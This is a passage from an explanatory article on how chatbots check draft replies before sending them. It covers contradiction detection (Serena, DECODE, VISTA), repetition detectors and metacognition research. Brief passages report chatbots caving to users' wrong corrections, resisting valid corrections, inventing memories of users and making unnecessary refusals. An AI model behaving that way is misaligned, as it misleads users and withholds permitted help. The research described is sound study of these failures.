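# How chatbots check their own replies for contradiction, repetition and insensitive content before sending them

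## What it means for a chatbot to check a reply before sending it

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text by predicting what comes next. In the simplest arrangement, the user sees whatever the model writes. A builder can also add a checker, software that inspects the model's draft before the user sees it and flags it if it looks flawed. The system can then write another reply, edit the draft, or send nothing.

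The flaws covered here are contradictions of something the chatbot said earlier, repetition, and offensive or insensitive content. Insensitive content is text that hurts or belittles someone given their situation, even if no word in it is offensive. For example, "You'll have so much free time now" can be harmless, but it is insensitive to a user who has just lost a job.

### How a model writes, and why fluent text goes wrong

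A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the conversation so far and its own unfinished reply. The software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software draws "all", that word is added to the text and the model computes new probabilities, with "the" now at 0.77. This repeats until the reply ends.

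Ordinary generation does not go back to change a token once it is in the draft. The chatbot chooses each token based on its likelihood given the context, which is not a measure of consistency or tact. Suppose a shop's chatbot has told a customer that the shop closes at six, and the customer later asks about coming by after work. The earlier answer is still in the context and usually makes "six" likely enough for the chatbot to repeat it. But "Yes, we're open until eight" is also a likely English sentence, and no separate step compares the new answer with the earlier one to check whether both can be true.

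Repetition comes from the same loop. The model's own words become part of the text it predicts from, so using a phrase once can make the model more likely to use it again.

Tactless replies often come from a wrong guess about the user. Jurafsky and Martin note that language models avoid asking clarification questions and so make wrong assumptions about what people want. Someone who writes "I keep thinking about my mother's birthday" may be planning a party or grieving. A cheerful list of gift ideas would be fluent either way, but tactless if the user is grieving.

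Developers train chatbots to avoid contradiction, repetition and insensitive content. After the model has learned to predict text from the web, they show it pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, and adjust it to produce the chosen kind. This lowers the overall rate of bad replies, but it does not check any particular reply. A chatbot that answers a million messages a day and gets one in a thousand wrong still sends a thousand flawed replies.

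### Object level and meta-level

Psychologists had terms for this kind of supervision long before chatbots needed it. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object level and supervises it. In monitoring, information from the object level changes the meta-level's picture of the situation. In control, information from the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level.

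Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, explains the distinction with the example of a student preparing for an exam. Reading, filling gaps by inference and memorising are all object-level work. Noticing that she has not learned chapter four is monitoring, and going back to it is control.

In a chatbot, the object level is the process that writes the reply. Detecting a flaw in the draft is monitoring, and repairing it by editing or replacing the reply is part of control. None of this requires consciousness. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) propose that "metacognition", when applied to AI, should mean a functional capacity to monitor and regulate one's own activity, without implying conscious introspection. In this sense, a few lines of code that check a draft against a list of forbidden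 phrases can do some meta-level monitoring.

Monitoring and control can occur separately. Nelson and Narens describe a mechanism that, like a spy, has information about a system but no power over it. A checker that only writes its flags to a log file is such a mechanism. Ji and colleagues would not call it metacognitive, since on their account a tracked signal is metacognitive only when evaluation or control can use it. Conversely, a chatbot that always rewrites its first draft, whatever the draft was like, exercises control without monitoring.

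Monitoring can also be wrong and still drive behaviour. Nelson and Narens treat people's reports about their own memory as readings from an imperfect instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions can be studied. In an earlier experiment they cite, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they went on to recall 49 percent. The students correctly stopped studying when they felt ready, but the feeling was mistaken. A chatbot's checker fails in the same way when it wrongly judges a bad draft to be acceptable and the chatbot sends it.

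People also edit their speech, and some of this editing seems to happen before they speak. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, analysed 959 spontaneous self-corrections and argued that speakers have little or no access to the process that produces their speech, and probably monitor it by parsing what they say, aloud or inwardly. Evidence for inward monitoring comes from experiments that prime people to swap the first sounds of two words, so that "tool kits" might come out as something ruder. Gauvin and Hartsuiker recount in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (2020) that people make fewer of these slips than harmless ones, and that their skin response rises even when they make no slip, which suggests that they caught the word internally. Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms*, found the same gap among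 32 German speakers, who slipped on 0.43 percent of the taboo pairs and 0.91 percent of the neutral ones. However, that is only about two slips per person in total, and the team mentions an earlier study with the opposite result. Gauvin and Hartsuiker also describe patients who understand speech and catch other people's errors but miss their own, which is a problem for Levelt's account.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

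A checker usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, and flags the draft when the score exceeds a threshold that the builder sets. It can err in both directions. Suppose a checker goes through 1,000 drafts, and human readers judge 50 of them flawed:

| | Flawed drafts | Sound drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

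The base rate is the share of drafts that are flawed before any checking, here 50 in 1,000, or 5 percent. Recall, also called "probability of detection" (Google, *Accuracy precision recall*), is the share of flawed drafts that the checker flags, 40 of 50, or 80 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of sound drafts that the checker flags, 95 of 950, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are flawed, 40 of 135, or about 30 percent.

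The false alarm rate and precision are easy to confuse because both are calculated using the same 95 wrongly flagged drafts. This checker flags only one in ten sound drafts, but seven in ten of its flags are wrong because sound drafts far outnumber flawed ones.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when flaws are rare. The checker in the table is right 895 times in 1,000, but one that never flagged anything would be right 950 times. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99 percent accurate but finds none of the 100.

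A lower threshold for flagging a draft catches more flawed drafts but also flags more sound ones. At the extreme, the checker flags every draft, so its recall is perfect but its verdicts don't help distinguish flawed drafts from sound ones.

How precise a check must be depends on what happens after it flags an error. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) discusses a system that turns text into mathematical equations and uses error signals with a precision of 0.488, which means slightly more than half are false alarms. The system still reached an overall accuracy of 0.877. Each signal triggered corrections by a more powerful language model, which can leave a correct answer unchanged after a false alarm. Detecting an error also doesn't provide the right answer. Shakarian points to a theoretical result on programs that assign labels to data, which shows that even a signal that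 identifies errors very accurately may not lead to corrections that improve the program's overall accuracy.

### Serena, an early system from end to end

In *Deep Learning Mental Health Dialogue System*, Brocki, Dyer and colleagues (2023) describe Serena, a counselling chatbot they built and put online. Serena belongs to an earlier generation: its core model had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whereas the largest models now have trillions. The team took a model that had learned to write from Reddit comments and trained it further on 14,300 pairs of a patient's prompt and a counsellor's answer. Serena is still a good first example because every part of its checking is public.

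For each user message, the core model generated ten candidate replies by beam search, a method that extends several likely continuations side by side, and assigned each reply a probability. The team had noticed that candidates with similar rankings differed enormously in quality, so they put all ten through a series of tests instead of sending the most probable one.

To test for contradiction, Serena used RoBERTa, a network that labels a pair of sentences as contradictory, neutral, or one implying the other. Serena applied it to the sentences within each candidate, and to the candidate and the user's message. A second network, from a collection called Detoxify, detected toxic language. It had been trained on a large set of online comments that people had labeled for threats, insults and similar content. To catch repetition, a third network converted each candidate into a list of numbers representing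 its meaning, and Serena rejected any candidate whose list was too similar to that of one of its earlier replies. Finally, Serena checked the candidates against a hand-made list of unwelcome phrases, including "I don't know what to say" and "you just have to get over it". Of the remaining candidates, Serena sent the one that the core model had rated most probable.

Checking a reply before sending it closely resembles reranking, in which a system generates several drafts and sends the one the checker scores best. Serena used its checkers only to reject drafts, then chose among the rest using the generator's own probabilities.

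The checking networks had one advantage over the left-to-right model whose replies they checked, because they could use the end of a sentence when assessing its beginning. They could do this because RoBERTa is an encoder, a type of network that, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, learns from the words on both sides of a gap and is mainly used to build classifiers.

The contradiction test never compared a candidate reply with earlier turns of the conversation, so Serena could have told a user in its second reply that anger was healthy and in its tenth that it was not, without failing any test. Brocki and colleagues report occasional "long-term incoherence". They also found that Serena often invented knowledge of the user, such as claiming to have met them before. None of the tests covered this, and the team added telltale phrases to the banned list as a stopgap.

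Test users also complained that Serena answered almost entirely in questions, which they found annoying and even rude. The team wrote rules to limit the number of questions, but the rules easily failed because a filter can only choose among the replies the generator produces, and often all of these were questions. Brocki and colleagues do not say what Serena did when all ten candidates failed the tests, and they give no recall or false alarm rate for any of the tests, so how much the checking improved the conversations is unknown.

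### The choices a builder faces

Anyone who builds such a check today has to make the same decisions as Serena's team, but with more options. One decision is which problems to look for. Serena's invented memories got through because nobody had built a test for them, and recall can't be measured for a target as vague as "bad reply."

A separate classifier can check the draft, as in Serena. A builder can also now ask the model to judge its own draft, or use a program that reads the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers the model computes internally at each token. There is some evidence that models can monitor themselves, though Ji and colleagues call the models' self-correction fragile and often dependent on prompts or outside verifiers.

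The timing of the check matters more than it did for Serena, which tested short, finished replies. Many chatbots now stream, showing the reply while the model is still writing it. Checking the whole draft before showing it makes the user wait. Checking each sentence or token as it is written avoids most of the wait but gives the checker less text to go on, and the user may have read half the reply before a flaw becomes apparent.

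Finally, the builder has to decide what the system does when a check flags a draft. The system can discard the draft and generate another (resampling), revise it, decline to answer, or pass the conversation to a person. It can also send the reply with an admission, a statement by the model that the reply has a particular flaw. This may be the best option when the model can detect the flaw but cannot write a better reply.

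## Detecting self-contradiction

To catch the contradictions that Serena's test missed, a checker has to compare the draft with the earlier conversation. *I like fish ♠, especially dolphins ♥* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) defines this task formally. A dialogue is a list of utterances u₀, u₁, …, uₙ, where an utterance is what one speaker says in one turn. For a chatbot that checks before sending, uₙ is the draft. The checker outputs 1 if uₙ contradicts anything earlier and 0 otherwise. Preferably, it also lists which utterances uₙ contradicts, by number, so that a person can check the flag and a model can use the earlier statements to rewrite the draft.

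Only conflicts with the chatbot's own statements count as self-contradiction. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the chatbot should contradict them.

### Natural language inference

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. Suppose the premise is "We close at six every day." The hypothesis "We close at six on Tuesdays" is an entailment, because it must be true if the premise is. "We sell shoes" is neutral. "We're open until eight on Tuesdays" is a contradiction. The RoBERTa network in Serena performed this task.

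Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, applied NLI to chatbots that contradict themselves. In one example, a bot answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and then "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor". One person can be both, but the team counted as a contradiction any two utterances that the same person is unlikely to make. Most users would probably agree, though a checker built on this definition will sometimes flag two statements that are both true.

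Their training data came from conversations in which crowd workers played characters described in a few sentences. Annotators reduced each of these sentences to a triple, such as (I, have_pet, dog), and the team matched utterances to the triples. The team treated two sentences with the same triple as an entailment and two sentences with clashing triples as a contradiction, such as liking and disliking cooking, being short and being tall, or having three sisters and having four. This produced about 310,000 training pairs. A network trained on them labelled 90 percent of the test pairs correctly. The same network trained on sentences from image captions labelled 47 percent correctly, so a contradiction checker needs training text that resembles what it will check.

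Welleck and colleagues then used their best network to rerank candidate replies, lowering each reply's score in proportion to the network's confidence that the reply contradicted the character's description. For questions about what the character has, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the description fell from 32.5 to 9 percent. For questions about what the character likes, it fell from 17.6 to 4.1 percent. However, the team had built every list of candidates to include ten replies that fitted the character and ten that clashed, so there was always a good reply to promote. A real generator may not produce one, as Serena showed when its lists contained only questions. The method also compared replies only with a fixed description, not with the conversation.

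### The DECODE study

Nie and colleagues wanted contradictions that arise in conversation, so they had crowd workers write them. The workers were given snippets from four existing collections of human dialogue and added one or two utterances, the last of which had to contradict something earlier. They also marked the lines it contradicted. No worker could contribute more than 20 dialogues, which kept one person's habits from dominating. The resulting dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 contradictory dialogues. Three more annotators confirmed the contradiction in 4,121 of them, and the researchers used only these for development and testing. The team also added an equal number of ordinary dialogues from the same collections.

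They compared two detectors, both based on RoBERTa. The whole-history detector joins all the earlier utterances into one text and estimates the probability that uₙ contradicts it. The pair detector compares uₙ with one earlier utterance at a time and keeps the highest score:

ŷ = max { f(uᵢ, uₙ) : uᵢ ∈ S }

Here S is the set of earlier utterances by the same speaker, f(uᵢ, uₙ) is the estimated probability that uₙ contradicts uᵢ, and ŷ is the score for the whole draft. Both detectors flag the draft if it scores above 0.5. The pair detector can also list every pair that scored above a threshold, which shows where the contradiction is.

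In one of the study's dialogues, a bot asks a person what they do for a living. The person asks the same question back, and the bot says it is a stay-at-home mom. The person then asks how many kids it has, and the bot replies that it doesn't have any yet but plans on getting married soon. S contains the bot's question about work and its claim to be a stay-at-home mom. The question asserts nothing, so pairing it with the reply might give a score of 0.02, while pairing the claim with the reply might give 0.95. The maximum is 0.95, so the detector flags the reply and points to the claim. Neither the claim nor the reply denies a word that the other affirms, so the detector must have learned that mothers have children.

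With these made-up scores, the average would have been 0.485, too low to flag the contradiction. In a longer conversation, the contradictory pair would barely affect the average. But taking the maximum makes a false alarm more likely as the conversation grows, because each added pair could trigger one. If each harmless pair had a 1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a reply that contradicted nothing would have a 39 percent chance of being flagged after 50 earlier utterances.

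Splitting the dialogue into pairs also discards context. If the bot had answered only "None yet", the detector would have compared "I am a stay at home mom" with "None yet". These clash because of the word "kids", which is in the other speaker's question and so not in S. Nie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, citing pronouns that refer to something the other speaker brought up.

The table gives the accuracy of both detectors after training on DECODE, in percent:

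| Test dialogues | Whole history | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 96.85 | 93.19 |
| Between people and bots | 70.03 | 84.69 |
| Contradicted turns removed | 34.4 | 78.4 |

The whole-history detector did better than the pair detector on dialogues like those it had trained on, and worse on the other tests. For the test in the last row, the team took contradictory dialogues and deleted the turns that the final utterance contradicted, so a perfect detector would flag none of them. The whole-history detector still flagged about two in three, and the pair detector about one in five. Nie and colleagues conclude that the whole-history detector had learned superficial patterns in the training data, which may explain its worse results on the other tests. A line written to contradict something may have a recognisable style, which remains when the contradiction is gone.

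### From test sets to real conversation

Half of the dialogues in the first two tests ended in a contradiction. To see how the pair detector would perform in use, Nie and colleagues ran it on complete conversations between people and bots, in which only 381 of 8,933 utterances (4.3 percent) were contradictions. The detector caught about 283 of them, a recall of 74.28 percent, but also raised about 900 false alarms, which left its precision at 23.94 percent. The team called the precision unsatisfactory but the recall acceptable, and saw a possible use for the detector in strictly blocking inconsistent replies. A system that blocked every flagged reply would discard about three sound replies for each contradiction it stopped. Precision may be lower in ordinary use, because the team had told some of the people to goad the bots into contradicting themselves.

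Reranking chooses among several replies instead of blocking one outright. The team tested it on BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They selected points in its earlier conversations with people, half where it had contradicted itself and half where it had not. At each point they generated new replies and chose the one that the pair detector scored best. With top-k sampling, which draws each token from the k most likely ones, the detector flagged 29.0 percent of replies without reranking and 1.1 percent with it. Human readers, however, found contradictions in 31.8 percent without reranking and 25.6 percent with it.

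The gap arises because the same detector both chose the replies and graded them. Reranking looks for a reply that the detector does not flag, and with 40 samples it nearly always finds one. But that reply can be a contradiction that the detector misses. Suppose 30 of the 40 samples contradict the conversation and 10 are sound. A detector with 74 percent recall and a 10 percent false alarm rate would leave about 8 contradictions and 9 sound replies unflagged. Nearly half of the unflagged replies would be contradictions, but the detector would count none. Nie and colleagues warn that the 1.1 percent is too optimistic. Anyone who uses a detector to choose replies needs people, or at least a different detector, to measure the result.

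Reranking also needs varied drafts. With beam search, BlenderBot's usual method, reranking reduced the share of replies the detector flagged from 38.1 to 22.7 percent. When the detector flagged the top candidate, many of the others were slight rephrasings of it. Human readers found that contradictions fell from 38.3 to 32.0 percent, about the same improvement as with top-k sampling. The detector's count fell much further with top-k sampling, but users got almost no additional benefit.

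### Large language models as contradiction checkers

A builder can now give a large language model the whole conversation and ask whether the draft reply contradicts any of it. In *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested several small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, which did this badly before further training. LLaMA3-8B had a recall of 96.1 percent but an accuracy of only 49.9 percent, about the same as chance, because it called nearly every dialogue contradictory. After further training on the team's own examples, its accuracy rose to 96.9 percent.

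That figure may be inflated because ChatGPT wrote the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two older collections of human conversation. A model could therefore score well by learning to tell ChatGPT's style from people's, the same kind of shortcut that made DECODE's whole-history detector fail.

*VISTA* (2025), by Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, describes a different design, which keeps a list of claims as the conversation proceeds. At each turn, a language model breaks the chatbot's reply into single claims, including those the reply takes for granted. For example, "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields the claims that embroidery is a needlework technique and that the speaker didn't know this. The model then compares each claim with a reference document and with the claims already on the list. The system adds verified claims and personal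 ones, such as opinions, to the list and leaves out claims that are contradicted or lack evidence.

Lewis and colleagues tried VISTA on 500 conversations, half of which contained a self-contradiction. They report F1, a single score that combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is low if either of them is low. They also tested the models without VISTA, by giving each one the conversation and asking for a verdict:

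| Model | Asked directly | VISTA, claims only | VISTA with full dialogue | Same, without stored claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 74.5 | 72.7 | 82.0 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.0 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 71.2 | 60.6 | 74.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 1.6 | 42.7 | 19.1 |

When GPT-5 compared claims without the dialogue, it missed 85 percent of the contradictions. Lewis and colleagues explain this with an example in which one claim says that the assistant's brother lives out of town and another says that the assistant's brother lives in the city. The two claims do not conflict on their own, since the assistant might have two brothers, but the conversation makes it clear that both are about the same one. A strict reader who sees only the claims is right not to flag them, so the problem is what the system gives the model to compare.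 DECODE's pairs suffered from the same loss of context.

When the models could see the dialogue, adding the stored claims made little difference to GPT-5 but raised DeepSeek-V3's F1 from 50.0 to 72.7. Weaker models seem to have trouble finding the relevant earlier statement on their own. Llama-3.1-8B's F1 of 67.0 in the first column is misleading. It flagged 94 percent of the contradictions, but only 52 percent of its flags were right, compared with 50 percent if it had flagged everything.

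For a strong model, the method that works best is the simplest one, showing it the conversation and the draft and asking whether the draft contradicts an earlier reply. For a weaker model, it is worth adding a list of the chatbot's earlier claims. The list should include the unsupported claims that VISTA leaves out, because a chatbot that invents an opening time in one reply and a different one in a later reply has given the user incompatible answers.

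The same caution applies to GPT-5's result as to DECODE's. GPT-5's figures imply a false alarm rate of 8 percent. At that rate, if contradictions were as rare as in Nie and colleagues' conversations, only about one in three of its flags would be correct.

### Contradictions among three or more statements

Some contradictions appear only when three or more statements are considered together. If a chatbot says that Anna was born before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Anna, any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. Welleck and colleagues excluded such cases, and DECODE's pair detector cannot find them because its score is the highest score among individual pairs.

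Language models sometimes contradict themselves, even on simple tasks. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked models to compare every pair in a set, such as which of two people was born first. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be lined up so that every arrow points forward. If the arrows form a loop, the answers contradict each other. The inconsistency score is roughly the share of arrows that point backwards in the best order the team could find. On three sets of 20 items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1 and 10 percent and o4-mini between 4 and 15 percent. Given a family tree, DeepSeek-R1 also inferred that one person was somebody's great-grandfather and somebody else's grandmother.

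These models date from 2025, and the experiment asked for hundreds of comparisons, which few users would do. Still, loops are easy to check for when a conversation is about dates, rankings or locations. A program can extract the relations, draw them as arrows and look for a loop. Comparing pairs would not reveal the loop.

### Newer models and longer conversations

Current chatbots often contradict themselves in subtle ways. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-contradiction as a later turn that conflicts with an earlier correct claim by shifting a qualifier or reframing it. For example, a chatbot might first say that a drug helped patients over 65 and later that it helped patients in general. The team used GPT-5.5 to generate pairs of conversations based on research papers and company filings. One conversation in each pair had a single turn with one of seven types of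 flaw. The team asked 21 models to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. A model got credit only if all three answers were right.

The 21 models all succeeded or all failed on only 2 of the 96 self-contradiction pairs that passed the automatic quality checks, compared with 52 of 156 pairs in which the flaw was an invented answer. This low agreement does not mean that self-contradiction is hard for the best models, because the models also split on 141 of 145 pairs with an unnecessary refusal, which was among the easiest flaws to catch in the study. The weakest models tended to call every kind of flaw "evasion", and that alone prevents unanimity. The result does show that the choice of model matters a great deal, and that a model can find the right turn and still misdescribe what is wrong with it.

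Conversation length is a separate difficulty. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) generated 100 conversations, each between 100,000 and 10 million tokens long, and tested four models on ten memory abilities with questions at the end. The models did worst at noticing and reconciling inconsistent statements from widely separated turns, scoring between 0.00 and about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

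Having the software retrieve the five most relevant exchanges did not help, nor did keeping running notes as VISTA does. Retrieval may even hide a contradiction by bringing up only one of the two statements. Length cannot fully explain the low scores, because they were just as low at 100,000 tokens, where the entire conversation fitted into the models' input. The test was also harder than a checker's job, because the models had to answer a question about the conversation without being pointed to a particular draft. All four models, including GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The near-zero scores are a reason to test a checker on conversations as long as its users', but they aren't evidence that current models would fail.

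### Telling a contradiction from a change of mind

A draft can conflict with an earlier reply and still be right. The user may have changed a request, or the chatbot may be correcting its own mistake. A checker that flags these drafts will push the chatbot back towards an outdated or wrong answer.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a system that tries to allow for this. The system was designed to grade conversations, but it could also run before a reply is sent, because it uses only the turns so far. At each turn, a language model extracts triples similar to those in Dialogue NLI and adds them to a graph of everything stated in the conversation. It also marks each property as exclusive or additive. Birthplace is exclusive, so a second birthplace is a conflict, but pet ownership is additive, since someone who owns a dog can also own a cat. Fixed rules then compare new triples with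 old ones about the same subject and look for negations, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", different numbers, and second values for exclusive properties. Most of these rules compare statements only with other statements, not with advice or hypotheticals.

Before the comparison, the system removes anything that the user has asked to change. In the paper's example, a user is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day", and in the next turn asks the chatbot to change it to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind". The chatbot's reply about the calmer slogan conflicts with its reply about the energetic one. But because the user's message contains the word "change", the system leaves the old slogan out of the comparison and doesn't flag the new reply.

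Shil and Samui describe the removal of the old slogan as temporary in one place and as a lasting mark in another. If the removal lasted only one turn, the old slogan would return to the comparison in the next, and the system could flag a correct reply for using the new one. Replacing the old slogan permanently is safer, because a later draft that goes back to "Fueling your day" would then count as the contradiction.

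The system recognises changes by five keywords: "change", "replace", "update", "switch" and "instead". It can therefore misread "Don't change the slogan", which contains a keyword, and miss "Actually, let's go with salmon", which contains none. Shil and Samui report a mean F1 of 79.8 for finding contradictions, against 60.4 for GPT-4o with the full conversation, but the evidence is thin because they built only six test conversations. Only one of the six involves a change by the user, and they give no separate score for it. In another conversation, "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor" counts as a conflict, though most people who do one also do the other. A current language model given the whole conversation can probably recognise a change of request more reliably than a list of five keywords allows, if it is instructed to look for one.

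*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) deals with follow-up messages that conflict with a user's earlier requirements when the user has not withdrawn them. For example, someone planning a vegetarian dinner might ask for a good chicken recipe twenty minutes later. The plan may have changed, the recipe may be for another day, or the user may have forgotten about a guest. The chatbot can't tell which from the two messages alone, so the sensible reply is to ask.

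If a user wrongly insists that a correct factual answer is mistaken and the chatbot gives in, the new reply is a contradiction even though the user asked for it. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers challenged the answers of five models, sometimes rightly and sometimes misleadingly. Some models resisted almost every correction, including the appropriate ones, while others readily changed their answers. A checker therefore needs some evidence that a new factual answer is true, whereas the user's word is enough for a change to their own preferences, such as a slogan or a dinner choice.

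The same applies when the chatbot changes its answer unprompted. Tang and colleagues do not count a genuine change of position as a flaw if the chatbot acknowledges it. A detector that compares only pairs of sentences may well flag "I told you six earlier, but that was wrong, we close at eight" because it conflicts with an earlier reply, even though the user knows which answer to rely on.

If the draft says only "we close at eight" and an earlier reply gave a different time, a flag is justified, but the flag does not show which time is wrong. Wen and colleagues' simpler editing method generally changes the later utterance to match the earlier one. If the shop does close at eight, that edit removes the contradiction but gives the customer the wrong time again.

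## Detecting repetition and getting out of it

A chatbot can repeat itself in three ways. In a verbatim loop, it writes the same words over and over. In paraphrased repetition, it makes the same point several times in one reply, in different words. It can also repeat an earlier turn, for example by suggesting a walk to a user who turned one down two messages ago. A detector built for one of these often misses the others.

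### Counting repeated words

A program can find verbatim loops by counting n-grams, which are sequences of n tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, flagged a reply if any 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. That is good enough for research, but a model stuck on a 30-token sentence would write 600 tokens before the rule detected the loop. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, used a faster rule. It flags a span of at least 4 tokens that occurs at least five times in a row, if the repetitions together fill at least 60 tokens. This rule would detect the same loop after 150 tokens.

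Exact matching misses repetition in numbered lists because the number changes on every line. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma 4 model to list the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. To catch this, the team's detector strips the numbering, capital letters and extra spaces from each line and flags four identical lines in a row. It also flags any stretch of 5 to 40 tokens that repeats three times in a row at the end of the text.

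The detector had a precision of 87.8 percent and a recall of 81.8 percent when compared with human judgments of 81 outputs. The team chose the sample to include many loops, so precision in ordinary use would probably be lower. The detector missed long repeated blocks and repeats that varied slightly. It also flagged some complete, correct lists of constellations because the model had checked its work by stating, letter by letter, that none began with W, X, Y or Z.

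Another approach is to look for general signs of a loop. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks the most recent text for three signs: few distinct tokens, high compressibility, and a long run of steps at which the model is very sure of the next token. Repetitive text is more compressible because a compression program stores a repeated passage only once. The detector acts only if the signs persist, since a short burst of repetition is often harmless.

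### Comparing meanings

Counting n-grams misses repetition when the words change. "Try to get more sleep" and "Rest is really important right now" give similar advice but share no words. A detector can instead compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Serena used these to reject replies too similar to its earlier ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

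The builder has to decide how similar two passages must be to count as repetition. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at a similarity of 0.99, which catches little beyond near-copies. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) uses a looser threshold for repetition across turns. It measures the share of sentences in a reply whose similarity to any sentence in an earlier turn exceeds 0.8. It also counts the four-token sequences that have appeared in an earlier turn. Both measures drift upwards as a conversation grows, because each new reply has more earlier text to match. A fixed threshold that works in the third turn may therefore flag too much in the thirtieth. A builder can limit this by comparing the draft with only the last few replies.

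Even comparing embeddings does not detect all repetition. A supportive chatbot may address a different problem in each reply but always validate the user's feelings and then give advice. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) sorted the sentences of supportive replies into ten kinds of move, including validation, questions and advice. When human supporters used a move in one reply, they repeated it in their next reply 27 percent of the time. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 did so 50 to 56 percent of the time.

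Word overlap captured part of this difference, with GPT-4's consecutive replies sharing about four times as many two-word sequences as people's did. BERTScore, which compares texts using embeddings of their individual words, showed no more repetition for GPT-4 (0.858) than for people (0.865). The people and the models were in different conversations, which may account for some of the gap, and all three models are old. But the repetition seems to matter to users, who were somewhat less willing to return to a chatbot that reused its moves more.

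A system could check for repeated moves before sending a reply by labelling the moves in the draft and comparing them with those in its previous reply. Zhan and colleagues trained a labeller that averaged an F1 of 0.80, though they used it to train chatbots rather than to check drafts. Training with it cut the reuse of moves by 26 percent in a model with 4 billion parameters.

A chatbot may also repeat an answer because it has few likely alternatives. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) calculates how likely this is. If a model gives answer y with probability q(y), regardless of its earlier attempts, two attempts agree with probability equal to the sum of q(y)² over all answers. A model that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time will repeat itself with probability 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 percent. Training that makes a model more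 certain raises this probability, and a user who says "try again" mostly gets the same reply.

### When repetition is wanted

None of these detectors can distinguish faulty repetition from appropriate repetition. A list of opening hours should use the same format on every line, programs repeat commands, and songs have choruses. *ToolTurns* (2026) describes a checker for simulated users' messages that flags "templating", the reuse of a sentence with only the key term swapped, but in a table or a form this pattern is consistent formatting. If a user asks to be reminded how many tablets to take, the right reply is nearly identical to the earlier one, and Serena's similarity test would have rejected it. Rewording the reply to pass such a test risks changing the number of tablets.

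A stricter definition can avoid these false alarms. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) counts a text as looping only if its content keeps recurring and the model fails to stop before the length limit. This excludes deliberate restatement, but a system that waits for the limit detects the loop only after the model has generated all the repeated text. The user's messages are a better guide for judging repetition across turns. If a user asks the same question again, they probably want the same answer, but a user who has just rejected some advice does not want to hear it again.

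### Why a loop is hard to leave

Each copy of a sentence in a reply makes another copy more likely. Chen and Wang showed in October 2026 that a common way of choosing tokens can make another copy certain.

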